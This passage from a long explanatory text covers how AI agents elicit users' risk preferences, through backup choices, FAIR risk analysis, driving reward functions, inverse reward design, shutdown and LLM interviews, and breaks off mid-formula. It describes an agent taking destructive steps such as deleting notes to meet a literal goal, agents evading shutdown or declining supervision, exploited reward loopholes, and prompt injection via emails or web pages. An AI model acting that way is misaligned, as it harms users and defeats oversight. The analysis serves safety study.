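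The agent would need to know the amounts as well as the ratio if the encrypted backup cost £100 a year more than the cloud backup. The condition would then become 0.025 × K < 0.011 × L + 100, and the switching point would be a ratio of 1.8 for someone who puts the cost of a leak at £20,000, but 0.45 for someone who puts it at £5,000.

When a user's answer is close to the switching point, errors in measuring preferences can also change which backup the answer favours. The earlier user considered a leak that was sure to happen as bad as a 30% chance of losing every file. That makes a permanent loss 1/0.30 = 3.3 times as bad as a leak, which favours the cloud backup. Correcting for loss aversion and probability weighting lowers the ratio to 1/0.58 = 1.7, which favours the encrypted backup.

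Wording can have a similar effect. In *Elicitation and Elucidation of Risk Preferences*, Ruhm, Atkins and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 80% of people preferred a 25% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50. When the experimenters described the same $50 as an insurance premium, 65% chose to pay it. Ruhm and colleagues recommend asking about the same preference in several contexts and considering the answers together. For the photographer, two versions of the question would probably be enough: which event would be worse and by how much, and whether she would accept 25 more leaks per 1,000 years to avoid 11 permanent losses.

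### Real figures for losing the files

The 4% chance of losing the laptop's files has to cover drive failure, theft, spilt coffee, accidental deletion and malware. Drive failure is the easiest of these to look up. Backblaze, a cloud storage company that publishes failure rates for its own equipment, reported a rate of 1.36% across 344,196 hard drives in 2025, down from 1.55% in 2024. Rates varied widely between models. In the last quarter of 2025, one eight-terabyte model failed at a rate of 10.29% a year, while two other models had no failures.

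These are hard disks in data centres, and a modern laptop usually has a solid-state drive. Tom's Hardware's *Backblaze Annual Failure Rates for SSDs in 2022* gives an annual failure rate below 1% for the company's solid-state drives, but Backblaze used them to start up its storage servers, not in laptops carried to weddings in a camera bag.

If the agent used only the drive failure rate, it would recommend the wrong backup. With a backup, the photographer loses her pictures only if she loses the laptop's copy and the backup fails too. The technician in the previous section thought that about 10% of restores fail, and 4% × 10% gives the table's 0.4% for the cloud backup. With the encrypted backup, she must also still have the key. The table's 1.5% implies a 31% chance that she can't find it, since 4% × (1 − 0.90 × 0.69) is about 1.5%. If Backblaze's 1.36% replaces the 4% and everything else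 stays the same, her expected loss becomes £177 with the cloud backup and £127 with the encrypted one. The agent would then recommend the encrypted backup, because it had ignored theft, accidents and deletion.

The multiplication also assumes that the laptop and the backup fail independently. Accidental deletion can break that assumption if the backup service copies the deletion.

### Real figures for leaks

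The Office for National Statistics estimated that people in England and Wales experienced 689,000 incidents of unauthorised access to their personal information in the year to June 2026, 29% more than the year before. The population aged 16 and over is about 49 million, so there were roughly 1.4 incidents per 100 people. The share of people affected must be somewhat lower, because some were victims more than once. But the estimate comes from a household survey, which misses incidents that people didn't notice.

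That survey excludes crimes against businesses, but the photographer is both a business and a private person. The same bulletin cites a separate survey in which 19% of businesses had been victims of at least one cybercrime in the past year. Australian figures for individuals are higher. In the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025*, which covers 10,593 internet users, 21.5% had experienced malware in the past year and 20.6% had experienced identity crime and misuse. A quarter of small and medium businesses reported cybercrime, according to the institute's *Rise in scams*.

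Much of this gap exists because the surveys measure different things. Malware that slows down a laptop isn't a leak, and not every cybercrime against a business is one. Still, an agent could find published support for a figure near 1% or near 20%, depending on how it classified the photographer and what it counted as a leak.

An agent can't work out the yearly chance of a breach from the security industry's breach reports alone. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, all at organisations. Ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, was involved in 48% of them, and human action or error played a part in 62%. To turn these shares of breaches into a yearly chance, an agent would need to know how many similar organisations had no breach.

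The choice between the two backups depends on how much more often files leak from one than from the other, which is 2.5 percentage points in the table. The most awkward gap in these surveys is that none of them compares people who use an ordinary cloud backup with people who encrypt everything, so the agent has to estimate that difference in leaks from what it knows about how they happen.

### Frequency times size

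Security analysts use a method called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) to build such estimates from smaller parts. The *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard, Version 3.0.1* (2021), from the industry consortium The Open Group, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. The analyst estimates the frequency by multiplying how often something acts against the data by the chance that it succeeds. If outsiders make two serious attempts a year on the photographer's cloud account, and each has a 1.5% chance of success, the frequency of leaks is 0.03 a year, which matches the 3% in the table.

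The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA) Standard, Version 2.0.1* (2021) sets out five stages:

1. Describe one loss scenario, including who bears the loss, what they lose and what causes it.
2. Estimate how often it happens.
3. Estimate how much it costs each time.
4. Combine the two.
5. Work out how each protective measure would change the result.

The Open Group advises against combining confidentiality, integrity and availability in one scenario, because the losses differ in kind and size. This example separates leaks from permanent losses for the same reason.

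Analysts enter ranges instead of single numbers, and each range should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. They can test a range by imagining a choice between two ways to win $1,000. They could win if the true value falls inside the range, or they could spin a wheel that wins 90% of the time. Someone who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

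Suppose the photographer's 90% range for the cost of a leak is £400 to £17,000. If the analyst fits a log-normal distribution to this range, half of all leaks cost less than £2,600, but a few very expensive ones raise the average to about £5,000. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation of thousands of years, drawing a random number of leaks for each year and a random cost for each leak. About 97% of the simulated years have no leak, and the average yearly cost is about £150, the same as 0.03 × £5,000.

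The simulation also gives the chance of an extreme year. A leak costs more than £17,000 in about 0.15% of years, or one in 670. Analysts can report the whole distribution, an average, a most likely value or a figure like this one, according to The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020). The choice depends on what the decision-maker has asked for.

FAIR divides losses into six forms: lost productivity, the cost of responding, replacement, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. It measures all six in money, and most describe losses to an organisation. Someone who loses the pictures of a parent's last birthday loses no productivity and has nothing to replace, so FAIR would price the loss at close to zero unless the owner supplied a value.

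It also counts only the data owner's losses. Harm to the counsellor's clients enters the calculation only if they sue him, complain or leave. A counsellor who cares about his clients would have to add any other harm to them himself, and the agent would have to ask him about it.

### Which inputs change the recommendation

The Open Group calls an estimate usefully precise when more precision wouldn't change the decision. An agent can check this with a sensitivity analysis, which tries a range of values for every input, as the earlier test did for utilities. The table below changes one of the photographer's inputs at a time and shows how much lower her expected loss is with the cloud backup than with the encrypted one. A negative figure means the encrypted backup is better. At the original values, her expected loss is £95 lower with the cloud backup.

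| Input | Original value | Range | Cloud backup's advantage at each end | Best backup changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the laptop's files | 4% | 2% to 8% | −£15 to £315 | 2.3% |
| Chance that a restore fails | 10% | 5% to 20% | £107 to £71 | no change in range |
| Chance that she can't find the key | 31% | 5% to 50% | −£89 to £235 | 17% |
| Chance of a leak with the cloud backup | 3% | 1% to 6% | £195 to −£55 | 4.9% |
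| Chance of a leak with the encrypted backup | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.5% | £75 to £145 | no change in range |
| Value of a permanent loss | £20,000 | £5,000 to £50,000 | −£70 to £425 | £11,400 |
| Value of a leak | £5,000 | £1,000 to £15,000 | £195 to −£155 | £8,800 |

Two of the seven inputs barely affect the result, so the agent can leave them as rough guesses. Each of the other five can reverse the recommendation. The photographer's own values change the result most, partly because their ranges are so wide, but the measurement problems described in earlier sections justify those ranges.

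Small changes can also add up. Changing the chance of losing the laptop's files to 3%, or the chance that she can't find the key to 25%, doesn't reverse the result by itself. Making both changes cuts the cloud backup's advantage from £95 to £10.

The counsellor's recommendation is much less sensitive to the probability estimates than the photographer's. Varying any of the five probabilities over the same ranges never makes the cloud backup better for him. The agent can therefore act for him on poor data, though the same data aren't enough to settle the photographer's choice.

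The agent should first address the risk that the photographer loses her key, because it can help reduce that risk. A 31% chance of losing the key is plausible if she keeps it only on the laptop. If she prints it, leaves a copy with her sister and checks once that it works, the chance might fall to 5%. The encrypted backup would then have a 0.58% chance of permanent loss, and her expected loss would be £141, well below the cloud backup's £230. The switching point would rise from 2.3 to about 14, so the cloud backup would be better only for someone who thought a permanent loss was more than about 14 times as bad as a leak. This would remove most of the need to measure anyone's utilities.

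### One attitude to risk in three forms

Suppose instead that the key stays where it is, and the photographer remembers that her clients have copies of most of the finished pictures, so she lowers the value of a permanent loss to £10,000. The encrypted backup now has a slightly lower expected loss, at £175 against £190. She adds that she is careful with money and worries most about a really bad year. The agent can express this caution in at least three ways, which give different answers.

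It could use a concave utility function, such as the square root of whatever she has left. If she has £25,000 in savings and never suffers both events in one year, the expected utility of the encrypted backup is

0.98 × √25,000 + 0.015 × √15,000 + 0.005 × √20,000 = 157.50

This is the utility of having £24,805 for certain, so for her the remaining risk is as bad as a sure loss of £195. With the cloud backup, the equivalent sure loss is £203. The encrypted backup is still slightly better, but if her savings were below about £16,000, the cloud backup would be better, because a permanent loss would cost her most of what she had.

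The agent could instead set a limit on a probability, such as a 1% chance of permanent loss per year. Only the cloud backup meets this limit. Ruhm and colleagues describe managers who want the chance of insolvency to be "acceptably small" and then have to agree on a number. A limit is easy to understand and check, but it doesn't account for how bad the event is. The photographer's 1% limit would rule out the encrypted backup whether a permanent loss cost her £10,000 or £10. It also doesn't distinguish among options that meet it, so a 2% limit would allow both backups and leave the agent without a recommendation. A limit of 1% a year still allows nearly a 10% chance of loss over ten years.

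The third form is conditional value at risk, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst years. For the worst 1% of years with the cloud backup, the calculation is

(0.4 × £10,000 + 0.6 × £5,000) / 1 = £7,000

because 0.4% of all years bring a permanent loss and a leak fills the remaining 0.6%. With the encrypted backup, permanent losses fill the whole of the worst 1%, so the average is £10,000 and the cloud backup is better.

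This result depends on the share of worst years used in the average. Over the worst 5% of years, the average loss is £3,800 for the cloud backup and £3,500 for the encrypted one. That 5% includes every year in which anything goes wrong with either backup, so the measure ranks them in the same order as expected loss does. The ranking reverses at a share of about 3.1%, and no user could be expected to have an opinion about that number.

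| Rule | Do nothing | Cloud backup | Encrypted backup | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | £500 | £190 | £175 | Encrypted |
| Equivalent sure loss, savings of £25,000 | £553 | £203 | £195 | Encrypted |
| Equivalent sure loss, savings of £12,000 | £672 | £226 | £240 | Cloud |
| Chance of permanent loss, limit of 1% | 4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | Cloud |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | £10,000 | £7,000 | £10,000 | Cloud |
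| Average of the worst 5% of years | £9,000 | £3,800 | £3,500 | Encrypted |

Over the worst 1% of years, the encrypted backup looks no better than doing nothing, although it makes a permanent loss less than half as likely. A simpler measure, the 90th percentile value-at-risk, does even worse. Ruhm and colleagues define it as the amount of loss at the 90th percentile, which is zero for all three options because even doing nothing leaves 94% of years free of trouble. Measures designed for an insurer that pays claims every year can miss the rare events that a household worries about.

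The tail measures also depend on whether bad events happen together. A criminal may copy the files before locking them, causing both a leak and a permanent loss. If the two events coincided as often as their probabilities allow, the expected losses wouldn't change, but the average loss in the worst 1% of years would rise to £9,000 with the cloud backup and £12,500 with the encrypted one.

Of the three forms, only the utility function always accounts for every outcome and its probability, so it is the best default for an agent that can obtain one. A limit makes more sense where an outside obligation, such as a contract, sets one. Before relying on any of these rules, the agent should show the owner which choice the rule leads to in a case like this, because "I'm careful with money" is compatible with every row of the table.

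### "No leak is acceptable"

The counsellor may refuse to put a number on a leak and reply that no leak is acceptable. As a probability limit, this means 0%, which none of the three options meets. No ordinary utility function can represent this preference either, and the same is true for the user who would accept no chance of losing the family photographs.

An agent that took him literally would start sensibly by encrypting everything. It would then look for ways to reduce the remaining 0.5%. It could close his email account, disconnect the laptop from the internet and cancel the backup, since every copy could be stolen. Erasing the notes is the surest way to prevent a leak from the laptop, and an agent with no other objective would have no reason not to do it.

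He almost certainly doesn't want this, and the agent can check by asking whether he would delete all his notes to remove the last 0.5% of risk. If he says no, he is accepting that risk in order to keep his notes. Deleting them would mean a certain loss of £5,000, while keeping them under the encrypted backup has an expected loss of 0.015 × £5,000 + 0.005 × K. If he prefers to keep them, the expected loss must be below £5,000, so K must be less than about £985,000. The agent could then ask whether he would pay £1,000 a year to halve the remaining chance. A second refusal would mean K is below £400,000.

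These ranges are still very wide, but the agent doesn't need to narrow them, because the encrypted backup is better than the cloud backup for any K above £2,200. His answer is therefore enough to choose a backup, even though it can't be used as a limit on risk. The agent should tell him that some chance of a leak remains, or he might believe it has done what he asked. It can also turn his reply into a hard limit on actions, such as a ban on uploading unencrypted notes or creating a public link to them.

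The agent could also leak data, and the 0.5% doesn't include that risk. An outsider could trick it into sending the notes elsewhere by hiding instructions in an email or web page it reads. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the counsellor shouldn't give an agent access to his clients' notes. If he already has, the agent can set up the encryption without opening the notes and then ask him to withdraw its access.

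## Reward functions for self-driving cars and the crash rates they accept

The photographer and the counsellor could say which loss they minded more, but engineers who train a car by reinforcement learning usually choose the values themselves. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. The engineers' reward function might add points for moving forward and subtract points for a crash. The total over a trip, called the return, serves as the utility, and the car learns whatever behaviour earns the highest average return.

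Every such function fixes an exchange rate between crashing and arriving, even if its author never thought about one. Suppose the car gets S points for arriving, loses C points for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. If q is the chance of a crash, driving has an expected return of

(1 − q) × S − q × C

This is above zero, and so better than staying parked, as long as

q < S / (S + C)

With a reward of S = 100 and a crash penalty of C = 1,000, the limit is 100/1,100, or one crash in eleven trips, though an engineer could easily think a penalty ten times the reward was strict. Lowering the limit to one crash in 100,000 trips with the same reward would require a penalty of about 10 million.

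The calculation is a standard gamble in reverse: the utilities are already in the code, and anyone can work out the probability from them.

### What published reward functions imply

In the survey *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021, published in a journal in 2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on learned driving, chose ten for close study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return from three trips, in which the car stays parked, arrives safely, or drives well until it crashes halfway.

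Presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is certain to end in a crash, but seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher. The table shows the two exceptions and three of the seven.

| Task | Staying parked | Crashing halfway | Arriving | Distance per crash at which driving and parking score the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd, 40 m | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | 1.02 km |
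| Turning at a junction, 20 m | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Driving round a roundabout, 125 m | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 | none, as a crash beats parking |
| Driving in a simulated town, 1 km | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none, as a crash beats parking |
| Town driving with a route planner, 1 km | −3,711 | 175 | 550 | none, as a crash beats parking |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash in the first row, which leaves out the car's speed. The full formula gives −2,342, and also their figure of 1.02 km.)

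In the first row, the car loses a tenth of a point every tenth of a second, so a parked car loses 120 points by the two-minute time limit. Driving has the same expected return as parking if the chance of a crash is 3.8%, or one trip in 26. Each trip is 40 metres long, so the distance per crash is about a kilometre.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between police-recorded crashes. Under the strictest of the nine functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score as well as a parked car. This implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per crash. A sober one would drive about 37 times as far between crashes, based on the risk ratio they used.

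These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and one of the seven functions that favour crashing was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. All nine functions also score arriving above crashing, so a car that can drive safely scores higher by doing so. The exchange rate matters when the car can't drive safely, as in thick fog, and should stay where it is.

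The seven functions go wrong mostly because the car earns points for speed or progress throughout the trip but loses points for a crash only once. In the simulated town, the car earns one point per metre. According to Knox and colleagues, it loses 0.00002 points for a total wreck, as much as it earns by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. It also loses two points for leaving its lane, but the main deterrent is losing the points it would have earned on the rest of the trip.

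### The other checks

The comparison with parking and the distance per crash are two of eight checks that the survey proposes for any reward function.

| Problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Rewards a way of driving as well as its results | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Scores a certain crash above staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Tolerates more crashes than a drunk teenager has | 9 of 9 |
| Has a loophole that the car learns to exploit | 1 clear example |
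| Leaves out something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Counts the same outcome twice | no count given |
| Tuned by trial and error | 8 of the 8 whose researchers described their process |
| Published without a full description of the task | 9 of 10 |

The first problem is reward shaping, in which engineers add points for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in lane, because a car that gets points only on arrival learns slowly. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Some methods add such incentives without changing which behaviour is best, but none of the eight shaped functions that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with that guarantee. Shaping also caused the one clear loophole, in which a racing car that earned more for staying in the middle of the track stayed there even when another line was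 faster.

The count of missing attributes comes from the 2023 version by Knox and colleagues, who call the count highly subjective. They checked each function against their own list of what matters in driving, which includes fuel, the law, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Even an obvious attribute can be hard to define. If a taxi earns points for the share of each route it completes, one that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi.

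### Why engineers don't just raise the penalty

A car that has only begun to learn crashes often. If the reward function gives 100 points for arriving and subtracts 10 million for a crash, a beginner that crashes on half its trips loses about 5 million points per trip on average. The car soon learns to avoid this loss by standing still, so it never learns to drive.

A huge penalty for a rare event also makes learning unstable. Suppose the car has improved until it crashes once in 100,000 trips. In about 99% of batches of 1,000 trips, it never crashes and averages 100 points a trip. In most of the rest it crashes once, and its average falls to about −9,900. The learning program therefore gets almost no information about safety for a long time, then receives an enormous correction that may have little to do with its latest change.

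Engineers try a reward function, watch what the car learns, adjust the numbers and try again. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. The final penalty is a number that made one learning program behave acceptably within the available training time. It isn't an estimate of how bad a crash is, and nobody knows how it will work with a different program or on different roads.

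Knox and colleagues suggest separating the choice of reward function from the problem of training the car. Engineers would first write down a true reward function with a crash penalty that people would accept on real roads. They would start training with a much smaller penalty and raise it to the true value as the car improved. They could also start from a car that already drives fairly well. Both remedies would leave a record of how large the engineers thought the crash penalty should be, though neither makes rare crashes easier to learn from.

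### Practice since the survey

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) still complain in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that researchers neglect reward design and usually treat safety as only a penalty for collisions. They build on the survey and describe a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the car loses points for every second it waits, it will eventually score higher by driving into the obstacle.

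One proposed reward function doesn't penalise a car for waiting too long, but does penalise it for getting dangerously close to other vehicles, before any crash happens. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, it reduced collisions by 21% on average compared with earlier reward functions, and the cars also made more progress.

That is a real improvement, but the penalty for crashing is still lenient. A car gets up to 1 point for arriving and loses between 0.5 and 1 for a collision, depending on its speed. Both values are then scaled by a common multiplier that Abouelazm and colleagues tuned by experiment. On these end-of-trip points alone, the break-even crash rate, S/(S + C), is at least a half for a car that earns the full point, so driving would beat waiting even if the car crashed on nearly half its trips. Points gained and lost along the way change this figure, but nothing ties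 the result to a crash rate that people would accept.

Cars on real roads crash far less often than any of these limits allow. The closest comparison with the survey's human figures is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for US insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, the robotaxi company, or one every 1.26 million km. Human drivers had 4.06 such crashes per million miles, or one every 400,000 km, according to Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

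Waymo's own, more recent figures report 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and the human averages include people who were drunk or distracted. The insurers' study also found a slightly higher crash rate than for humans in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Nobody can work out from a crash record what objectives a company trained its cars on, so these results don't show that the reward functions in the research papers work. But a limit of one crash per kilometre would allow about a million times as many crashes as driverless cars now have.

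### Reading a reward function as evidence

If engineers can't write the right reward function, a robot could treat the one they wrote as evidence of what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that an engineer chooses a reward function because it leads to good behaviour in the settings where the engineer tests it. The robot should therefore trust the function in those settings and be unsure about it elsewhere.

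Suppose a reward function is a list of weights, one for each type of terrain. Let v be the weights the engineer wrote and w the weights the engineer really meant. Let f(v) be the amount of each terrain the robot crosses in training when it follows v. Then w·f(v), which multiplies each amount by its true weight and adds up the results, is the true value of that behaviour. The probability that an engineer who means w will write v is

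P(v | w) = exp(β × w·f(v)) / Σ exp(β × w·f(v′))

where the sum runs over every reward function v′ the engineer could have written. The number β measures how good the engineer is at the job. At β = 0 the engineer chooses at random, and as β grows, the best choice becomes almost certain. The robot multiplies this likelihood by its prior for w to get its new probabilities.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that encounters lava after training only on grass and dirt. In a version with invented numbers, the training map has two routes to the target, one over four squares of grass and one over six squares of dirt. The engineer can set the reward at −3 per square of grass and −1 per square of dirt, which sends the robot over the dirt, or at −1 for both, which sends it over the grass. The engineer chooses the first option. The map has no lava, so the weight for lava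 stays at 0.

Before reading this, the robot assigns equal probability to four possible intentions. In each, the true weight of grass is either −3 or −1, and the true weight of lava is either 0 or −50.

- If grass is really −3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12. With β = 1, the chance that the engineer writes the first version is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), or 99.8%.
- If grass is really −1, the dirt route is still worth −6 but the grass route is worth −4. The chance falls to e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 12%.

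The probability that the engineer minds grass therefore rises from 50% to 89%. Neither route crosses lava, so its weight drops out of the formula, the zero beside it gives the robot no evidence either way, and the probability that lava is terrible stays at exactly 50%.

On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of lava or go round over ten squares of dirt. Under a literal reading of the written reward, the lava scores 0 and the dirt −10, so the robot would drive into the lava. With its new probabilities, the lava has an expected value of 2 × 0.5 × (−50) = −50, which is worse than the dirt's −10, so the robot goes round.

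This result depends on the prior. If the robot had started with only a 5% probability that lava was terrible, the expected value of driving in would have been −5, better than the −10 for going round, and it would have driven in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. A robot that compares worst cases would compare −100 with −10 and go round even at 5%, but it would also avoid wet leaves, fresh snow and anything else it had never seen, so somebody still has to choose how risk-averse it should be.

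In simulated grid worlds, the combination did substantially better than following the written reward literally. It also helped when two sensors' readings had always matched in training but later conflicted. The literal robot went to squares that registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other, while the cautious robot found a target that registered on both.

The method needs a list of possible true rewards, a prior over them and an accurate record of the training settings. It also assumes that the engineer wrote a reward that works reasonably well in those settings. Trial-and-error tuning fits this assumption fairly well, because engineers who tune this way stop when the behaviour in training looks right. The calculation is difficult because the formula sums over every reward function the engineer might have written, and the robot must plan a route for each one. Hadfield-Menell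 and colleagues approximate the sum, either with a sample of reward functions or by treating the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of good driving.

Later work relaxed some of these demands. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the engineer writes a separate reward function for each training setting instead of one that works in all of them, and the robot combines the evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to take any form, as long as the robot can hold and update a prior over it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still treats the true reward as unknown and the written one as an approximation to it.

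### Robots that defer, and people who can't compare

A written reward function is only one kind of evidence about what someone wants, along with their choices and conversation. An assistance game is a general model of the problem in which a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows, and the robot has to learn it from what the human does.

Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues analysed a version in which the robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the human block it. Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. A human who always knows best would allow the action only if it was good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, asking is still worth 5. But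 if the robot is certain the action is worth 10, it gets 10 by acting and only 9 by asking this human, so it has no reason to accept supervision.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a more general result. The robot always stays under supervision if the human is perfectly rational, but when the human makes mistakes, it stays under supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the human wants. A learning system that outputs a single best guess at the human's utilities doesn't meet this condition.

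Benavoli and colleagues then drop completeness, the axiom that a person can compare any two options. Companies often train language models by showing people two answers and making them pick the better one. Someone who can't compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot will interpret this as a mistake and have less reason to defer to that person, even though they didn't make one. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to say that two options are incomparable. For a self-driving car, the two options might be a slightly higher risk to its passenger and a slightly higher risk to a cyclist.

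### Harms with no finite price

Every number in a reward function is finite, so enough progress can always outweigh a crash. Many people think some harms should never be outweighed this way. Utilities that represent this view are called non-Archimedean because they drop the Archimedean property, which rules out infinitely large differences in value. They also violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

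The simplest non-Archimedean utility is an ordered list of numbers. An agent compares two options by their first numbers and looks at the second numbers only if the first are equal. This is called lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way.

Benavoli and colleagues use such a list for an agent that must let people switch it off. If evading shutdown loses an agent 1,000 points and finishing the task earns it 1,001, an ordinary agent will evade shutdown. With a bigger penalty, it will still do so for a sufficiently valuable task. If obedience to the shutdown instruction comes first on the list and the task second, no task is valuable enough to justify evading shutdown. Obedience has to mean doing what the person has said, whether that is to stop or to carry on, because an agent that simply valued being off would try to get someone to press the button.

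The standard reply is that a strict priority lets tiny differences in risk decide almost every choice. If a car puts avoiding deaths first and travel time second, it must choose a five-hour route with a 1 in 10,000,001 chance of a death over a 20-minute route with a 1 in 10,000,000 chance. Staying parked would be better still, unless it were just as dangerous. Two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so travel time would almost never count. Some systems that rank driving rules have a version of this problem. They give progress the lowest priority, and Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a car trained this way may learn never to move.

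People refuse to drive only when the danger is large enough, as in a bad storm. Governments put a price on small risks. The survey by Knox and colleagues cites the US Department of Transportation's figure of $11.6 million for each death prevented, as of 2020. At that price, the safer route's advantage is worth about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. The figure applies to small reductions in risk, and accepting it doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for $11.6 million.

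A strict priority works better for obeying shutdown instructions than for avoiding crashes, because an agent usually controls whether it obeys. Many ways of doing a task involve full obedience, so they tie on the first number and the agent can use the second to choose among them. If the first number is the probability of obeying, the ties disappear, and the agent would have to prioritize protecting its off switch from every conceivable fault over any useful work. The counsellor who would accept no chance of a leak had the same problem, and a ban on particular actions solved it for him.

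An engineer could instead program the car to ignore any risk below some threshold, such as a one in a million chance of a death per trip. The car could then drive, but a million trips just below the threshold would still cause about one death on average. To choose the threshold, the engineer also has to decide how much risk a trip is worth, which the strict priority was supposed to avoid.

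## Language models that interview the user

An agent can treat a user's answers as evidence of what the user wants, just as a robot can treat a written reward function as evidence of what an engineer wants. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a method that keeps a probability distribution over a patient's utility function, with a prior based on other patients, and always asks the question with the highest value of information. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes a method that also penalizes each question, accounts for the chance that the user answers wrongly, and plans several questions ahead.

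Both systems asked standard-gamble questions about a fixed list of outcomes. A language model can ask almost anything and accept answers in ordinary words, but somebody still has to convert those answers into numbers.

### Interviews, written instructions and examples

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested GATE (generative active task elicitation), a method in which a language model interviews the user. Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes describing either which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. They then judged 16 articles, 28 situations or 54 addresses, and GPT-4 tried to predict their judgements from what they had said.

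GPT-4 asked one group of participants open-ended questions, asked another group yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group invented examples to judge. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In the article task, one more group labelled real headlines picked at random, and another labelled real headlines picked to cover a variety of topics.

The main score measured how much the interview raised the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answers, and how quickly. On the article task, open-ended questions scored higher than both written paragraphs and labelled examples. They also scored higher than written paragraphs on the email address task, and about the same as written paragraphs on the stolen bread task. Much of the gain was in speed. After the full five minutes, the interviews were generally still ahead, but the difference was not always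 statistically significant, and each method had only about 20 to 30 participants per task.

Participants generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to answer yes or no or judge an example. Those who wrote paragraphs overestimated how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant in the email task wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The business students who forgot their own top objectives had the same difficulty. An interviewer can help by raising cases the user hasn't thought of.

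### Separating the conversation from the calculation

In GATE, the language model has to infer from the interview transcript how much the user cares about each thing. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate statistical model for this. In the paper's system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of a news article, such as whether it discusses science. The statistical model keeps a probability distribution over the weight the user gives to each feature and picks the most informative pair of options for the user to compare. GPT-4 then puts the comparison into words.

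Handa and colleagues tested several versions of the system, with about 40 people per version. Participants chose between two real articles in each of 15 pairs. Given the same questions and answers, the statistical model predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did. People expressed their preferences much less accurately when they had to interpret the raw lists of features themselves than when the questions were put into words.

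Participants could easily rank the features, but their rankings predicted their choices poorly. A ranking leaves out how much each feature matters.

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) presents PEBOL, a system that starts from the items instead of a list of features. PEBOL keeps a probability distribution over how much the user would like each item. It uses these distributions to select an item, and a language model writes a short question about one aspect of it.

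### How GUIDE represents a user

GUIDE, which Tiwari and colleagues published in September 2026, builds on OPEN and accepts a wider range of answers. Its test case is choosing an investment portfolio. It scores each portfolio on several dimensions, such as income or low fees, which correspond roughly to objectives. It calculates these scores from measured features of the portfolio, which serve as attributes. The utility of portfolio k is a weighted sum:

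u(k) = Σ w(d) × s(d, k)

Here s(d, k) is the portfolio's score on dimension d, and w(d) is the user's weight for that dimension, with the weights scaled to add up to 1.

GUIDE doesn't know the weights, so it keeps 200 candidate users, each with a complete set of weights and a probability of being the real one. Each answer raises the probability of the candidates who were likely to give it and lowers that of the others. When the user chooses between two options, GUIDE uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for noisy choices:

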